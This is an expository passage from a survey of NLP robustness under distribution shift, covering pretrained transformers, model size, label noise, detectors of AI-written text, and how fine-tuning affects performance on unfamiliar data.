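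Reviews of Chinese and Italian restaurants are probably much alike. When the text changed more, pretraining no longer guaranteed stable accuracy, even in sentiment tasks. BERT Base held up when moved between Amazon reviews of men's and women's clothing, but did poorly when moved from baby clothes to music.

Hendrycks and colleagues also tested whether models become less confident on unfamiliar text. They trained classifiers on SST-2 reviews, ran them on text from five other sources, including newsgroup posts and news sentences, and set a confidence threshold for each model that flagged 95% of the outside text. At that threshold, the word2vec LSTM also flagged 92% of ordinary SST-2 reviews, so its confidence was almost useless as a warning. BERT Large flagged 31% of them and RoBERTa 43%.

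### Differences among the transformers

Larger versions of BERT and ALBERT did not have smaller gaps. From SST-2 to IMDb, BERT Large lost 5.3 points and BERT Base lost 4.4. On MSRpar, the larger model did much worse. These results cover only two or three sizes of two model families, so they are limited evidence about the effect of size. Later experiments have tested many more models.

The evidence that distillation hurts is weaker. DistilBERT is a small model trained to reproduce a larger one's outputs, a method called distillation. It lost 10.2 points from CNN to the Daily Mail and BERT Base lost 6.6, but their target drops were only 1.9 and 1.5 points. On Yelp, DistilBERT's accuracy rose by about half a point on average when the cuisine changed.

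RoBERTa usually lost less than BERT Large. On MSRpar, for instance, RoBERTa lost 15.8 points and BERT Large lost 24.7. Hendrycks and colleagues attribute this to RoBERTa's larger and more varied pretraining text. On Yelp, neither model lost much, and the two were level.

### What could explain the advantage

Pretrained transformers differ from an LSTM on word vectors in architecture, training text and training procedure, and they are more accurate to begin with. To tell which of these differences matters, researchers need pairs of models that differ in only one respect. Such pairs are rare, but several experiments come close.

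Hendrycks and colleagues argue that higher accuracy alone is a flawed explanation for why pretrained models lose less on unfamiliar text, because gains in accuracy do not reliably shrink the gap. Miller, Krauth and colleagues (2020) test this more strictly in *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models*. They evaluated more than 100 models built for SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages. They hired workers to write new questions in the same way about New York Times articles, Reddit posts and Amazon reviews, so that only the source of the passages changed. The table shows F1 scores for four of the models. Its last column gives the loss in logits, treating F1 as if it were an accuracy.

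| Model | SQuAD | Amazon | Absolute drop | Difference in logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiDAF, an LSTM model | 77.2 | 56.2 | 21.0 | 0.97 |
| BiDAF with self-attention and ELMo | 85.9 | 69.2 | 16.7 | 1.00 |
| BERT Large | 92.7 | 80.8 | 11.9 | 1.10 |
| XLNet-123, a pretrained transformer | 94.9 | 85.7 | 9.2 | 1.13 |

The strongest model lost half as many points as the weakest between SQuAD and Amazon, but slightly more when the loss is measured in logits. Across all the models, a straight line on the probit scale explained 94% of the variation in the Amazon scores. Most transformers therefore did about as well on Amazon as their SQuAD scores would predict, which is enough to explain their smaller drops. People answering the same questions lost only 3.0 points, from 95.1 to 92.1, so unanswerable questions do not explain the models' losses.

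The results are different for natural language inference. In *Calibration of Pre-trained Transformers*, Desai and Durrett (2020) trained models on the caption-based SNLI and tested them on the more varied MNLI. ESIM, an LSTM model that uses GloVe vectors, scored 88.3% on SNLI and 60.9% on MNLI, while BERT scored 90.0% and 73.5%. BERT's lead grew from 1.7 points on familiar text to 12.6 on unfamiliar text, far more than the small difference in initial accuracy can explain.

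In the same paper, pretrained transformers did not always lose less accuracy than ESIM. Losses were similar when models trained to judge whether two Quora questions mean the same were tested on tweets, with ESIM losing 3.8 points, BERT 2.6 and RoBERTa 4.4. BERT lost more than ESIM at choosing the likeliest of four continuations of a scene, falling from 79.4% on SWAG to 34.5% on its successor, HellaSWAG, while ESIM fell from 52.1% to 32.1%. But HellaSWAG is a challenge set that exploits the weaknesses of pretrained models, and ESIM had less accuracy to lose because it started closer to the 25% that guessing would give. A smaller study, *BloomNet* (2021), which classified educational learning outcomes, found a drop of about 20% for both pretrained transformers and older models.

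To show what the architecture contributes, a transformer would have to be tested without pretraining. The study by Fried and colleagues included such a model, a newer parser that used a transformer's self-attention but learned only from Wall Street Journal sentences. When moved to web text, it lost 11.1 points of F1, while an LSTM parser lost 12.4. In logits, the transformer lost 1.10 and the LSTM 1.04, so the difference in starting accuracy again accounts for the transformer's smaller F1 loss. The two parsers also build their trees differently, so the comparison does not perfectly isolate the effect of the architecture.

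Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, trained a randomly initialised BERT on MNLI. It scored 67.9% on MNLI, below ESIM's 78.1%, and both models scored about 50% on the challenge set HANS, which is chance level. With pretraining, the same network scored 84.5% on MNLI and 62.5% on HANS. Without pretraining, the transformer architecture did not improve on ESIM's accuracy or robustness, at least when trained on only a few hundred thousand examples.

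ELMo is the opposite case, pretraining without a transformer, because it supplies word representations from a pretrained LSTM. In the question-answering results above, the model with ELMo falls between BiDAF and BERT in both accuracy and absolute drop, and its drop in logits is about the same as theirs. Pretraining an LSTM helped in the same way as pretraining a transformer, but by a smaller amount.

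GloVe learned its vectors from about 840 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), while BERT pretrained on about 3 billion. Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that the amount of text cannot fully explain the difference in robustness. It could still matter among models of one type, since GloVe stores a single vector per word whatever the context and so learns much less from each sentence than BERT does. RoBERTa Base has the same architecture as BERT Base and pretrained on about ten times as much text. In experiments by Tu and colleagues, it scored 74.1% on HANS, compared with 62.5% for BERT Base. RoBERTa's developers also changed the training procedure, so a proper test would vary only the size of the corpus.

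**Diversity of text.** The useful comparison is between a narrow pretraining corpus and a broad one of equal size, but none of these experiments makes it under domain shift. Fried and colleagues did find a hint that the content of the corpus matters. Adding BERT, pretrained on books and Wikipedia, to their LSTM parser removed 55% of its errors on general English prose and 38% on biomedical text. On Chinese, it removed 50% on the familiar newswire and 25% on broadcast conversations. If a broad corpus helps partly by including text similar to the test domain, a model pretrained on books should not be expected to help much with conversation.

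The pretraining objective may help even without outside text, because a model must use context to recover hidden or altered words. In *Downstream Datasets Make Surprisingly Good Pretraining Corpora*, Krishna, Garg and colleagues (2022) pretrained small ELECTRA transformers, each on only the text of the training set it would later be fine-tuned on. On seven of ten datasets, these models beat an ELECTRA pretrained on a much larger corpus of books and Wikipedia. On the paraphrase test PAWS, a model with random initial weights scored 50.0%, one pretrained on PAWS text 97.5%, and one pretrained on the larger corpus 97.3%.

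This is good evidence that much of the gain in ordinary accuracy comes from the pretraining objective. It does not settle whether the same is true of robustness, because Krishna and colleagues fine-tuned and tested each model on the same dataset. Fine-tuning their two kinds of pretrained model on SNLI and testing them on MNLI would show whether a model needs outside text to lose less accuracy on unfamiliar genres. Their MNLI scores suggest that it might. When MNLI was the training set, the model pretrained on its text scored 78.4% and the model pretrained on the large corpus scored 82.3%, one of the few cases where outside text clearly helped more.

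### Rare counterexamples and wrong labels

Tu and colleagues studied why pretrained models do better on challenge sets such as HANS, which targets the word-overlap shortcut of assuming that one sentence follows from another because they share words. In 727 of MNLI's roughly 393,000 training examples, every word of the second sentence appears in the first, but the second does not follow from the first. Tu and colleagues suspected that pretrained models were learning from these few examples, which contradict the shortcut.

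To check, they removed training examples in which the second sentence does not follow from the first, starting with the pairs that share the most words. Accuracy on HANS fell for every model, and when the removals reached 6.4%, most pretrained models did no better than models without pretraining. Removing the same number of random examples did not do similar harm. Pretraining therefore helped on HANS by letting models learn a rule from very few examples. When the training data contained hardly any such examples, the breadth of the pretraining text did not make up for the lack of them.

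This also explains why longer fine-tuning helped. BERT Base reached its final accuracy on MNLI after about three passes through the data, but its HANS score kept rising until about the tenth, because the model fitted the rare examples more slowly. An earlier study that stopped fine-tuning sooner reported almost the same accuracy on MNLI but 53.8% on HANS, compared with 62.5% for Tu and colleagues.

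Pretraining helped much less on a version of PAWS built from Quora questions, where swapped words change the meaning ("Are all dogs smart or can some be dumb?"). After training on ordinary Quora pairs, BERT Base scored 36.1%, below the 40.6% for BERT without pretraining, and the best pretrained model scored 42.6%. The Quora data has only 247 counterexamples of this kind, and they are harder to learn from than those for HANS. When Tu and colleagues trained models directly on challenge examples, the models quickly reached 100% on HANS but struggled to reach 90% on PAWS with nearly 12,000 examples.

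*Pretrained Transformers Do not Always Improve Robustness* tests ten of the same models as Hendrycks and colleagues and reaches an apparently opposite conclusion, but it tests robustness to wrong training labels, with no change of domain. The experiment kept the film reviews of SST-2 and IMDb and flipped some of the training labels, leaving the test labels correct. With 30% of the training labels flipped, the word2vec LSTM fell from 86.3% to 82.9%, and RoBERTa fell from 94.3% to 69.8%.

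The result is plausible, since a flexible model that can learn a rule from a few hundred examples may also learn a few hundred mistakes, but the evidence is weaker than the figures suggest. In a separate list of each model's maximum accuracy, RoBERTa reaches 88.7% at the same noise level, still above the LSTM. The paper's summary for transformers as a group also uses different models at different noise levels. The paper's robustness measure divides the change in noise by the change in accuracy, so any model with a flat curve scores well, and averaged word2vec vectors scored highest. Their accuracy stayed near 80% at every noise level except 50%, where all ten models did about as well as guessing.

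### Detectors of AI-written text

Most recent comparisons of simple and neural classifiers concern detectors of AI-written text. In these studies, the test text often differs from the training text in both its topic and the AI model that wrote it. Many of the studies report AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a random AI-written text a higher score than a random human-written one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

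In *Detecting the Machine*, Baidya, Baidya and Chawla (2026) trained detectors on HC3, which pairs human answers with ChatGPT answers, and tested them on Reddit questions answered by people and by another model, Mistral-7B. Three detectors had nearly the same AUROC on HC3: RoBERTa with 0.9994, a small ConvNet without pretraining with 0.9995, and XGBoost, a collection of decision trees using more than 60 measures of style, with 0.9996. On the new data, RoBERTa scored 0.974, the ConvNet 0.830 and XGBoost 0.863. Because the HC3 scores were so close, RoBERTa does best on every measure based on these scores, although scores so near the maximum could hide real differences in quality. BERT, ELECTRA and DistilBERT also stayed above 0.94, while logistic regression on 22 simple features fell from 0.888 to 0.741.

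El Attar, Dönmez and colleagues (2026) found almost the reverse in *A Systematic Analysis of Linguistic Features in AI-Generated English Text Detection*. They trained detectors on ten kinds of text written by people and by 30 language models, then tested them on four new kinds, with AI versions written by GPT-4 and GPT-5.6. Their simple detector was a linear classifier using 284 measures of grammar, vocabulary and style, and their strongest neural detector was Longformer, a pretrained transformer for long texts.

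| Comparison | Measure | Simple classifier | Pretrained transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baidya and colleagues, ChatGPT to Mistral-7B | AUROC | ConvNet: 0.9995 to 0.830 | RoBERTa: 0.9994 to 0.974 |
| El Attar and colleagues, new domains and models | Macro F1 | Linear: 0.832 to 0.811 | Longformer: 0.907 to 0.703 |
| El Attar and colleagues, same test | AUROC | Linear: 0.969 to 0.883 | Longformer: 0.985 to 0.892 |

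The simple classifier was much more robust than Longformer on macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for human and AI text, but the two lost about the same amount of AUROC. Macro F1 depends on the cut-off score above which the detector labels a text as AI-written, whereas AUROC depends only on how the scores rank the texts. Longformer still ranked the new texts well, but its old cut-off no longer worked well for them.

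Other pretrained detectors show the same problem. Baidya and colleagues found that the transformer DeBERTa kept an AUROC of 0.876 on the Reddit data, but its accuracy fell to 57% because it gave most human texts high scores too. In *Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2026) set the cut-off of a fine-tuned RoBERTa so that it wrongly flagged only 1% of human texts. It caught 80% of the AI texts in MAGE, the benchmark it was trained on, but only 4% of those in another benchmark. Adapting the detector to a few labelled examples from the new domain recovered part of such losses.

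Simple classifiers can also do much worse on unfamiliar text. *Writerslogic at PAN 2026* (Condrey, 2026) describes an entry in a competition to classify AI systems' written reasoning as safe or unsafe. The training texts were long and in a single language, while the test texts were short and in more than 15 languages. Logistic regression on weighted word counts fell from a macro F1 of 0.793 to 0.500, and XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual transformer, fell from 0.834 to 0.448. Logistic regression did better on the test texts, but neither model was of much use. *WaveDetect* (2026) also reports that fine-tuned RoBERTa detectors performed at or below chance on some unseen topics. On topics kept out of training, *AI Generated Text Detection* (2026) found that an LSTM and DistilBERT both reached about 88% accuracy, compared with 83% for logistic regression on word counts.

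How much a simple detector's performance drops on unfamiliar text depends heavily on the features people choose for it. In another part of the competition, on detecting AI-written solutions, Condrey used a feature that looked for the heading "Final Answer:", which DeepSeek-R1 often writes. The feature was active in 93.6% of the training texts, all of them mathematics, and in none of the test texts, most of which came from business, finance and coding. El Attar and colleagues found that three measures of vocabulary richness gave a macro F1 of 0.894 on their new domains, better than all 284 features together. They ranked the groups of features using scores from that same test, so the figure is probably somewhat too high, but vocabulary richness was also the most useful group on familiar text.

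## Model size when every model is fine-tuned

Hendrycks and colleagues found no benefit from size among the few model sizes they compared. *Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models* (Awadalla, Wortsman and colleagues, 2022) found that GPT models with billions of parameters were more robust to unfamiliar text than smaller models after fine-tuning on a few examples. Those models also differed from the smaller ones in architecture, so size may not be the reason.

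To isolate the effect of size, a study needs to compare a family of models that differ in little else, fine-tune them all on the same labelled data, and account for the higher ID accuracy that larger models usually reach.

### Comparing models at equal accuracy

In *Are Sample-Efficient NLP Models More Robust?*, Liu, Kumar and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned BERT models of five sizes. The smallest, BERT Tiny, has 2 layers and represents each token with 128 numbers. BERT Large has 24 layers and uses 1,024 numbers per token.

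Their 14 datasets cover three tasks. For sentiment, they fine-tuned on SST-2 or IMDb and tested on the other and on Amazon reviews of films and television. For NLI, they fine-tuned on MNLI or SNLI and tested on the other, on clinical text (MedNLI) and on the challenge set HANS. For question answering, they fine-tuned on SQuAD or NaturalQuestions and tested on sets that included trivia questions, biomedical questions (BioASQ) and the four new SQuAD test sets that Miller and colleagues built.

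If every model were fine-tuned on all of MNLI, the larger ones would score higher on MNLI itself, and a comparison of OOD scores would mix that advantage with any added robustness. Liu and colleagues therefore fine-tuned each model many times, on subsamples of different sizes. Each run gives an ID score and an OOD score, and the runs together give a curve of OOD accuracy against ID accuracy for that model. For example, if BERT Small reaches 75% on MNLI after 50,000 examples and BERT Large reaches it after 5,000, the model with the higher SNLI score at that point has more effective robustness there. This method compares models directly at the same ID accuracy, without fitting a trend line through a large collection of models.

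In this example BERT Large also has higher sample efficiency: it needs fewer labelled examples to reach a given ID accuracy. One might expect such a model to be more robust, because it has had less chance to pick up quirks of the training set. For example, if the word "cat" never appears in the SNLI examples a model is trained on, the model cannot learn from them that "cat" happens to go with contradictions in SNLI.

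Liu and colleagues also chose the learning rate and other training settings separately for every model and subsample size. Otherwise, settings that suited BERT Base could have made BERT Tiny or BERT Large look worse than it was.

### Results by task

The table shows how three changes affected OOD accuracy at equal ID accuracy, averaged over the test sets for each task.

| Change | Sentiment | NLI | Question answering |
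|---|---|---|---|
| Larger BERT | Higher | About the same | About the same |
| RoBERTa pretrained on more text | Higher | Higher | About the same |
| Prompt-based fine-tuning of BERT Base | Higher, with few examples | Higher, with few examples | Not tested |

Larger BERT models had higher sample efficiency on every task, but their average OOD accuracy was higher than that of smaller models with the same ID accuracy only on sentiment. Even on sentiment, BERT Large did no better than BERT Base until both reached about 92% on IMDb. Liu and colleagues suspect that the lower part of the BERT Large curve is unreliable because it comes from runs on fewer than 1,000 examples.

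For NLI and question answering, the curves of accuracy on unfamiliar text against ID accuracy are nearly the same for models of different sizes. When both models learn from the same labelled examples, a larger model still gets more right on unfamiliar text than a smaller one, because its ID accuracy is also higher. A small model with enough extra labels to match the larger model's ID accuracy would do about as well on unfamiliar text. These results cover only the lower end of the size range, because BERT Large is small by current standards.

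The RoBERTa experiment varied only the amount of pretraining text, unlike the comparison of BERT with RoBERTa. Every model was RoBERTa Base, pretrained on 10 million, 100 million or 1 billion tokens of web text. More text raised average OOD accuracy at equal ID accuracy for sentiment and NLI. It did not affect the question-answering average, although it did help on BioASQ after fine-tuning on SQuAD. Liu and colleagues do not say why more text helped on NLI when a larger network did not. Extra text may cover more of the vocabulary and genres of the test sets, which extra layers can't do.

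Standard fine-tuning adds a new output layer with random weights to the pretrained network. Prompt-based fine-tuning instead turns the task into filling in a blank, such as a review followed by "It was ___", so that the model can use the word predictions it learned in pretraining. This made BERT Base more robust on average, but the advantage shrank as the training set grew and was gone by about 130 examples for sentiment and 1,000 for NLI. When models were trained on MNLI and tested on SNLI, prompts reduced the number of labelled examples needed but did not improve robustness. Zero-shot models, which use no labelled examples, were no more robust than prompt-based fine-tuning, scoring on or below its curve.

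### Short reviews and long ones

Averages also hide the clearest case of larger models losing more accuracy. When Liu and colleagues fine-tuned BERT models on SST-2 and tested them on IMDb, the larger models scored higher on SST-2 but no higher on IMDb. At any given SST-2 accuracy, the larger model was therefore less robust. BERT Large also lost more accuracy than BERT Base in the 2020 result on the same pair of datasets.

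Liu and colleagues attribute this to length. A model fine-tuned on the single sentences of SST-2 has to judge IMDb reviews far longer than any of its labelled examples, and extra layers do not help with that. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it directly, for example by cutting the IMDb reviews down to a sentence or two. The two datasets also differ in who wrote the reviews and how they were labelled.

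Much larger models have since closed most of this gap. In *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness* (Gupta, Rajendhran and colleagues, 2023), T5-11B, a transformer with 11 billion parameters, scored 96.0% on SST-2 and 95.3% on IMDb. Its gap is well below those of RoBERTa and the bag-of-words model, whether measured by the error ratio (1.17) or the difference in logits (0.17). Size may not explain all of the improvement, because T5's pretraining also included many labelled tasks, and BERT's did not.

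### Saturated test splits

Gupta and colleagues examined which common robustness tests are still informative about current models. They listed the pairs of training set and test set used in 177 papers published at the main language-processing conferences between 2020 and 2022. They kept only the training sets that at least four of the papers had used, which left 13 training sets and 101 pairs, or splits. On each training set, they fine-tuned 19 models from five families (RoBERTa, DeBERTa, OPT, GPT-2 and T5), ranging from 60 million to 13 billion parameters. For most models, the scores are averages over three training runs.

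They treat a split as no longer useful if some model scores above 90% ID and loses at most 3 points OOD. Fourteen splits were saturated in this sense, many of them pairs of sentiment datasets. The first four rows below show saturated splits, and the last four show splits that remain hard. Each row gives the one of the 19 models that lost the least OOD on that split.

| Fine-tuned on | Tested on | Model | ID score | OOD score |
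|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | IMDb | T5-11B | 96.0 | 95.3 |
| SST-2 | Amazon reviews | T5-11B | 96.0 | 95.7 |
| IMDb | SST-2 | DeBERTa Base | 91.4 | 91.1 |
| MNLI | SNLI | T5-11B | 91.5 | 90.2 |
| SNLI | DNLI (dialogue) | T5-Large | 91.2 | 60.4 |
| Quora question pairs | PAWS, Quora version | T5-11B | 92.1 | 50.8 |
| SQuAD | NaturalQuestions | OPT-6.7B | 91.8 | 65.6 |
| SQuAD | RACE (school exams) | T5-11B | 93.8 | 57.1 |

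On most of the saturated splits, even a small model lost little accuracy. The smallest GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, lost 0.6 points between SST-2 and a dataset of Rotten Tomatoes reviews. That split was a weak test, because the sentences in SST-2 also come from Rotten Tomatoes reviews.

Once small models pass a test, it can't show whether larger ones are more robust. There is almost no gap on these splits at any model size, and Gupta and colleagues warn against basing further robustness research on them.

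Because their rule uses the absolute drop, it is lenient for very accurate models. It also uses only the best result among the 19 models, so a split can count as solved even when most of them lose more than 3 points on it.

### Splits that stay hard

Nearly all the splits for claim verification and paraphrase recognition, and every split for reading comprehension, remained hard. In reading comprehension, no model scored above 90 F1 while keeping a similar score on the new text.

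Some of these losses come from harder test sets. OPT-6.7B lost 26.2 points between SQuAD and NaturalQuestions, but it scored only 80.4 on NaturalQuestions even when fine-tuned on that dataset. Its target drop was therefore 14.8 points, which is still large for a model pretrained on so much text.

The largest model did not always have the smallest drop in score. From SQuAD to QuAC, a dataset of questions asked in conversation, the smallest GPT-2 dropped least, from 76.1 to 16.4. From MNLI to one part of HANS, OPT-125M dropped least, from 74.4% to 56.1%. Both models had low ID scores, which limited how far they could fall, so these rankings by absolute drop are weak evidence of robustness.

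Gupta and colleagues also tested models on challenge sets, including only those with at least 85% ID accuracy because weaker models would not be deployed. Sentiment classifiers did well on their challenge sets, but NLI results were mixed. The best model scored 98.9% on the part of HANS where the two sentences only share words. Where the second sentence is a continuous run of words from the first, the best score was 70.3%, compared with 50% for guessing. The best scores on the three rounds of ANLI were 66.0%, 53.5% and 49.6%.

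A larger model can be only slightly more accurate, as on the Quora version of PAWS. The best pretrained model in the 2020 study by Tu and colleagues scored 42.6% on it, and T5-11B reached only about 51%. Tu and colleagues had attributed the low scores to a shortage of counterexamples in the training data.

Gupta and colleagues also fine-tuned T5-11B on WANLI, an NLI dataset that crowd workers and a language model built together. The model was the same size as before, but with the new labelled data it no longer failed on any part of HANS or on two challenge sets derived from SNLI. Its ID accuracy was only 78.3%, so it had less accuracy to lose than a model fine-tuned on SNLI. Still, better labelled data helped more on these tests than any increase in size among the 19 models.

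### Basic skills and small edits

CheckList tests individual skills instead of overall accuracy, using short, simple tests like the unit tests in software. Some check an easy case directly. Others edit the input and check that the answer stays the same after an irrelevant edit, such as adding a typo, or changes after a relevant one. For a model that detects duplicate questions, a test of negation might pair "How do I become a pilot?" with "How do I avoid becoming a pilot?"

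All 19 models scored above 89% on the ordinary test set of Quora question pairs. Their CheckList scores were much lower and varied more, with a low of 51% for OPT-125M. Each model scored above 95% on fewer than 45% of the 53 tests. On seven tests, covering five skills, no model scored above 60%.

Larger models did better overall, and T5-3B and T5-11B clearly beat the smaller T5 models. But within each family, scores levelled off well short of the top. On several tests, accuracy fell by 10 points or more from one size to the next. Accuracy was flat across sizes on many of the tests that models passed easily, so scaling had not produced those successes. Gupta and colleagues also fine-tuned two newer 13-billion-parameter models, LLaMA-2 and TüLU-2, and saw no improvement over T5-11B.

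Contrast sets test whether a model can follow small changes in a text. An expert takes an ordinary test item and writes several near-copies, most with a different right answer. A model is consistent on a set only if it gets every item right. In this experiment, Gupta and colleagues tested only Flan-T5-11B, an instruction-tuned version of T5. Its instruction-tuning data included the training sets of all the tasks but one. Each prompt also contained eight solved examples.

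Flan-T5-11B did much better on the original items than on whole contrast sets, with film reviews as the main exception. Part of this difference is expected, because a model that gets 90% of items right, with its mistakes spread at random, would get every item right in only 66% of sets of four. Comparing consistency, the share of sets answered entirely correctly, with the 2020 results avoids this problem. Consistency rose well above those results on some datasets, including film reviews and two reading comprehension tests. On others, such as the yes/no questions of BoolQ, the model's ordinary accuracy improved but its consistency did not rise to match. Asking the model to write out its reasoning first did not raise consistency on any dataset.

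Gupta and colleagues were more sceptical of adversarial attacks. Using GPT-4 as the judge, they estimated that three of five common attack methods changed the correct answer in about 40% of cases, so the "fooled" model was often right. They also added a filter that tries to detect edited text. When they counted only edits that kept the right answer and got past the filter, one attack's success rate against GPT-2 XL fell from 94.9% to 6%. The 6% figure makes the model look more robust than it is, because the filter was trained on the same attack. Even so, high success rates in older papers are weak evidence that models of any size are fragile.

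### Why some studies find that size helps

Calderon and colleagues conclude that larger fine-tuned models lose less accuracy on a new domain, mainly in classification tasks. This seems to contradict Liu and colleagues, who found no such effect for NLI or question answering. Much of the disagreement arises because Calderon and colleagues compared absolute drops between models with different ID scores, whereas Liu and colleagues compared OOD scores at equal ID accuracy.

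We can apply several measures to the published scores for RoBERTa Base and RoBERTa Large. These are F1 scores, which we treat as accuracies. They are averages over all pairs of domains, so differences in difficulty between domains cancel out.

| Task | Model | ID | OOD | Absolute drop | Error ratio | Difference in logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Base | 95.13 | 91.67 | 3.46 | 1.71 | 0.57 |
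| Sentiment | Large | 95.76 | 92.79 | 2.97 | 1.70 | 0.56 |
| NLI | Base | 85.76 | 83.13 | 2.63 | 1.18 | 0.20 |
| NLI | Large | 89.29 | 87.81 | 1.48 | 1.14 | 0.15 |
| Question answering | Base | 74.01 | 73.15 | 0.86 | 1.03 | 0.04 |
| Question answering | Large | 82.01 | 81.72 | 0.29 | 1.02 | 0.02 |

In sentiment, the larger model's drop is half a point smaller, but the error ratio and the difference in logits are nearly the same for both models. A slightly more accurate model would be expected to have a slightly smaller drop. In NLI, the larger model lost less on every measure, so the choice of measure does not explain the result. This still does not establish that the larger model is more robust than its accuracy predicts, because a single trend line on the logit scale, with a slope slightly above 1, would pass through both models. Two models are too few to tell whether they share a trend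 line.

The studies also tested different kinds of shift. Calderon and colleagues moved models between topics or genres within one task, such as from fiction to travel guides in MNLI, with the same number of training examples and similar label frequencies in every domain. Liu and colleagues moved them between datasets that different people had built in different ways, and included HANS in their NLI tests. A larger model might handle a new topic better but be just as likely to rely on a shortcut that works on its training data.

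Larger models have little room to improve on some tasks. Question answering in the Calderon benchmark draws all its domains from Wikipedia, and both RoBERTa models lost less than a point. The largest gap in the benchmark was in aspect-based sentiment analysis, in which a model has to find both a reviewer's opinion and what it is about, such as a laptop's battery. Fine-tuned models of all sizes lost 23.0 points on average. Size made almost no difference, since RoBERTa Large lost 23.9 points and DeBERTa Large lost 21.8. An average over tasks therefore depends on the mix of nearly solved, very hard and intermediate tasks.

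Boglioni and colleagues similarly criticize earlier work that compared fine-tuned models across several OOD test sets without controlling for ID accuracy or for the size and quality of the pretrained models. As a result, a model that was better overall could appear more robust.

### A fixed recipe up to 14 billion parameters

*Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (Oh and Gobet, 2026) kept the training recipe fixed over a much wider range of model sizes. Oh and Gobet fine-tuned 14 models, with between 135 million and 14 billion parameters, to predict people's choices in psychology experiments. They trained every model with the same learning rate on the same dataset, Psych-101, which contains plain-text descriptions of 10.7 million choices from 160 experiments. They used LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of added weights. The "rank"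 of a LoRA determines how many weights it adds.

Some of the smaller models Oh and Gobet tested had input limits too short for whole sessions, and one lost almost 40% of the trials as a result. They therefore based their main conclusions on eight models from the Qwen3 and Llama 3 families, which all had the same input limit. Including the models with shorter limits would have made size look more useful than it is.

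The ID test used new participants in familiar experiments, and the OOD test used 18 experiments absent from the fine-tuning data. The score is the average negative log-likelihood in nats, which is lower when the model gives a higher probability to what the person chose. The eight models scored between 0.509 and 0.537 on the ID test, which corresponds to a typical probability of 58% to 60% for the person's choice. On the OOD test, they scored between 0.788 and 1.033, a typical probability of 36% to 45%.

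The next table shows how much better a model with ten times as many parameters did, in nats.

| Family | ID, before fine-tuning | OOD, before fine-tuning | ID, after fine-tuning | OOD, after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 0.062 | 0.118 | 0.014 | 0.104 |
| Llama 3 | 0.177 | 0.204 | 0.026 | 0.172 |

After fine-tuning, the larger models scored almost the same as the smaller ones on familiar experiments but kept most of their advantage on new ones. Because the scores on familiar experiments were so close, this is much stronger evidence that size helps on unfamiliar text than a smaller absolute drop in score would be.

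The eight models may differ in quality despite their nearly equal ID scores, as could the detectors of AI-written text. People's choices are partly random, so even a perfect model could not predict them all, and the eight models may be close to that limit. Other settings can also make up for size on the ID test. The 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 with a rank of 64 scored 0.513, slightly better than the 14-billion-parameter one with a rank of 4. With a fixed recipe, the learning rate may also suit some sizes better than others. Liu and colleagues avoided this problem by tuning each model separately.

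Larger models were already better at predicting choices in the new experiments before fine-tuning on the psychology data, which suggests that most of their lead came from pretraining. All 14 fine-tuned models beat the untuned 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 on familiar experiments, but only three beat it on new ones.

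## Whether fine-tuning wears away robustness gained in pretraining

In Oh and Gobet's study, fine-tuning helped models far more on familiar experiments than on new ones. That could mean fine-tuning teaches a model little about unfamiliar text, or that it weakens some of the broad ability the model gained in pretraining. Most of the evidence from text comes from question answering, where researchers can change the source of the passages and keep nearly everything else the same.

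### Test sets that change only the passages

Miller and colleagues built SQuAD test sets from the *New York Times*, Reddit and Amazon reviews, and a fourth from Wikipedia to check their procedure. They drew 48 new Wikipedia articles from the list that SQuAD's creators had used, taking the text from around SQuAD's release in 2016. They gave crowd workers the same instructions, interface and inflation-adjusted pay. The models' scores on the new Wikipedia set differed from their original scores by 1.5 F1 points on average, so repeating the procedure did little by itself to lower scores.

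Changing the source of the text lowered the models' scores more, by an average of 3.8 points on the *New York Times*, 14.0 on Reddit and 17.4 on Amazon. When Miller and colleagues answered about 1,000 questions from each set, their own scores fell by 0.1, 2.9 and 3.0 points. They also checked whether the new sets had harder kinds of answer, more complicated sentences or more questions that need reasoning, but these differences explained only a small part of the models' drops.

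Models that scored higher on SQuAD also scored higher on every other test set. Each extra point on SQuAD went with about 1.2 extra points on Reddit and 1.4 on Amazon, so a model that gains on SQuAD but stays level on Amazon is falling behind the trend.

### More than 350 models

*Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models* extends this work to more than 350 models, with between 11 million and 175 billion parameters. Awadalla and colleagues used SQuAD as the in-distribution dataset and 15 others as out-of-distribution datasets, including Miller's four and sets covering trivia, film plots, school science and medical articles. They plotted each model's average out-of-distribution score against its SQuAD score on the logit scale and measured effective robustness relative to a trend fitted to the fully fine-tuned models.

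| How the model learned the task | What training changes | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning with a new output layer | All weights | About zero, since these models set the trend |
| Prompt-based fine-tuning on a few examples | All weights, with no new layer | Higher |
| Adapters, prefix tuning or LoRA | A small share of weights, or a small added set | About the same as tuning every weight |
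| RXF or FreeLB, which disturb the inputs during training | All weights | About zero |
| Zero-shot or few-shot prompting | Nothing | Much higher |

The fully fine-tuned models followed the same trend whether they resembled BERT, GPT or T5. Among the BERT and GPT-2 models, size was not strongly related to effective robustness, which agrees with what Liu and colleagues found for question answering.

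The best fine-tuned model beat the best prompted model by more than 10 points on SQuAD, yet the two had similar average scores on the other 15 sets. Because these are different models, the comparison can't show what fine-tuning did to either. Awadalla and colleagues ran a better test by fine-tuning the same GPT models on 16 SQuAD examples, then 32, and so on up to 1,024, with three random samples at each size. As the number of examples grew, the models improved on SQuAD but their effective robustness fell. Liu and colleagues saw the advantage of prompt-based fine-tuning shrink in the same way on other tasks.

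Some of the 15 sets differ from the average. On SearchQA, which pairs quiz-show questions with passages from Google searches, prompted models were no more robust than fine-tuned ones, apart from two of the largest, GPT-J and OPT-175B. On DROP, which often requires arithmetic, fine-tuned models improved quickly once they passed about 70 F1 on SQuAD, which a trend fitted to weaker models would not have predicted.

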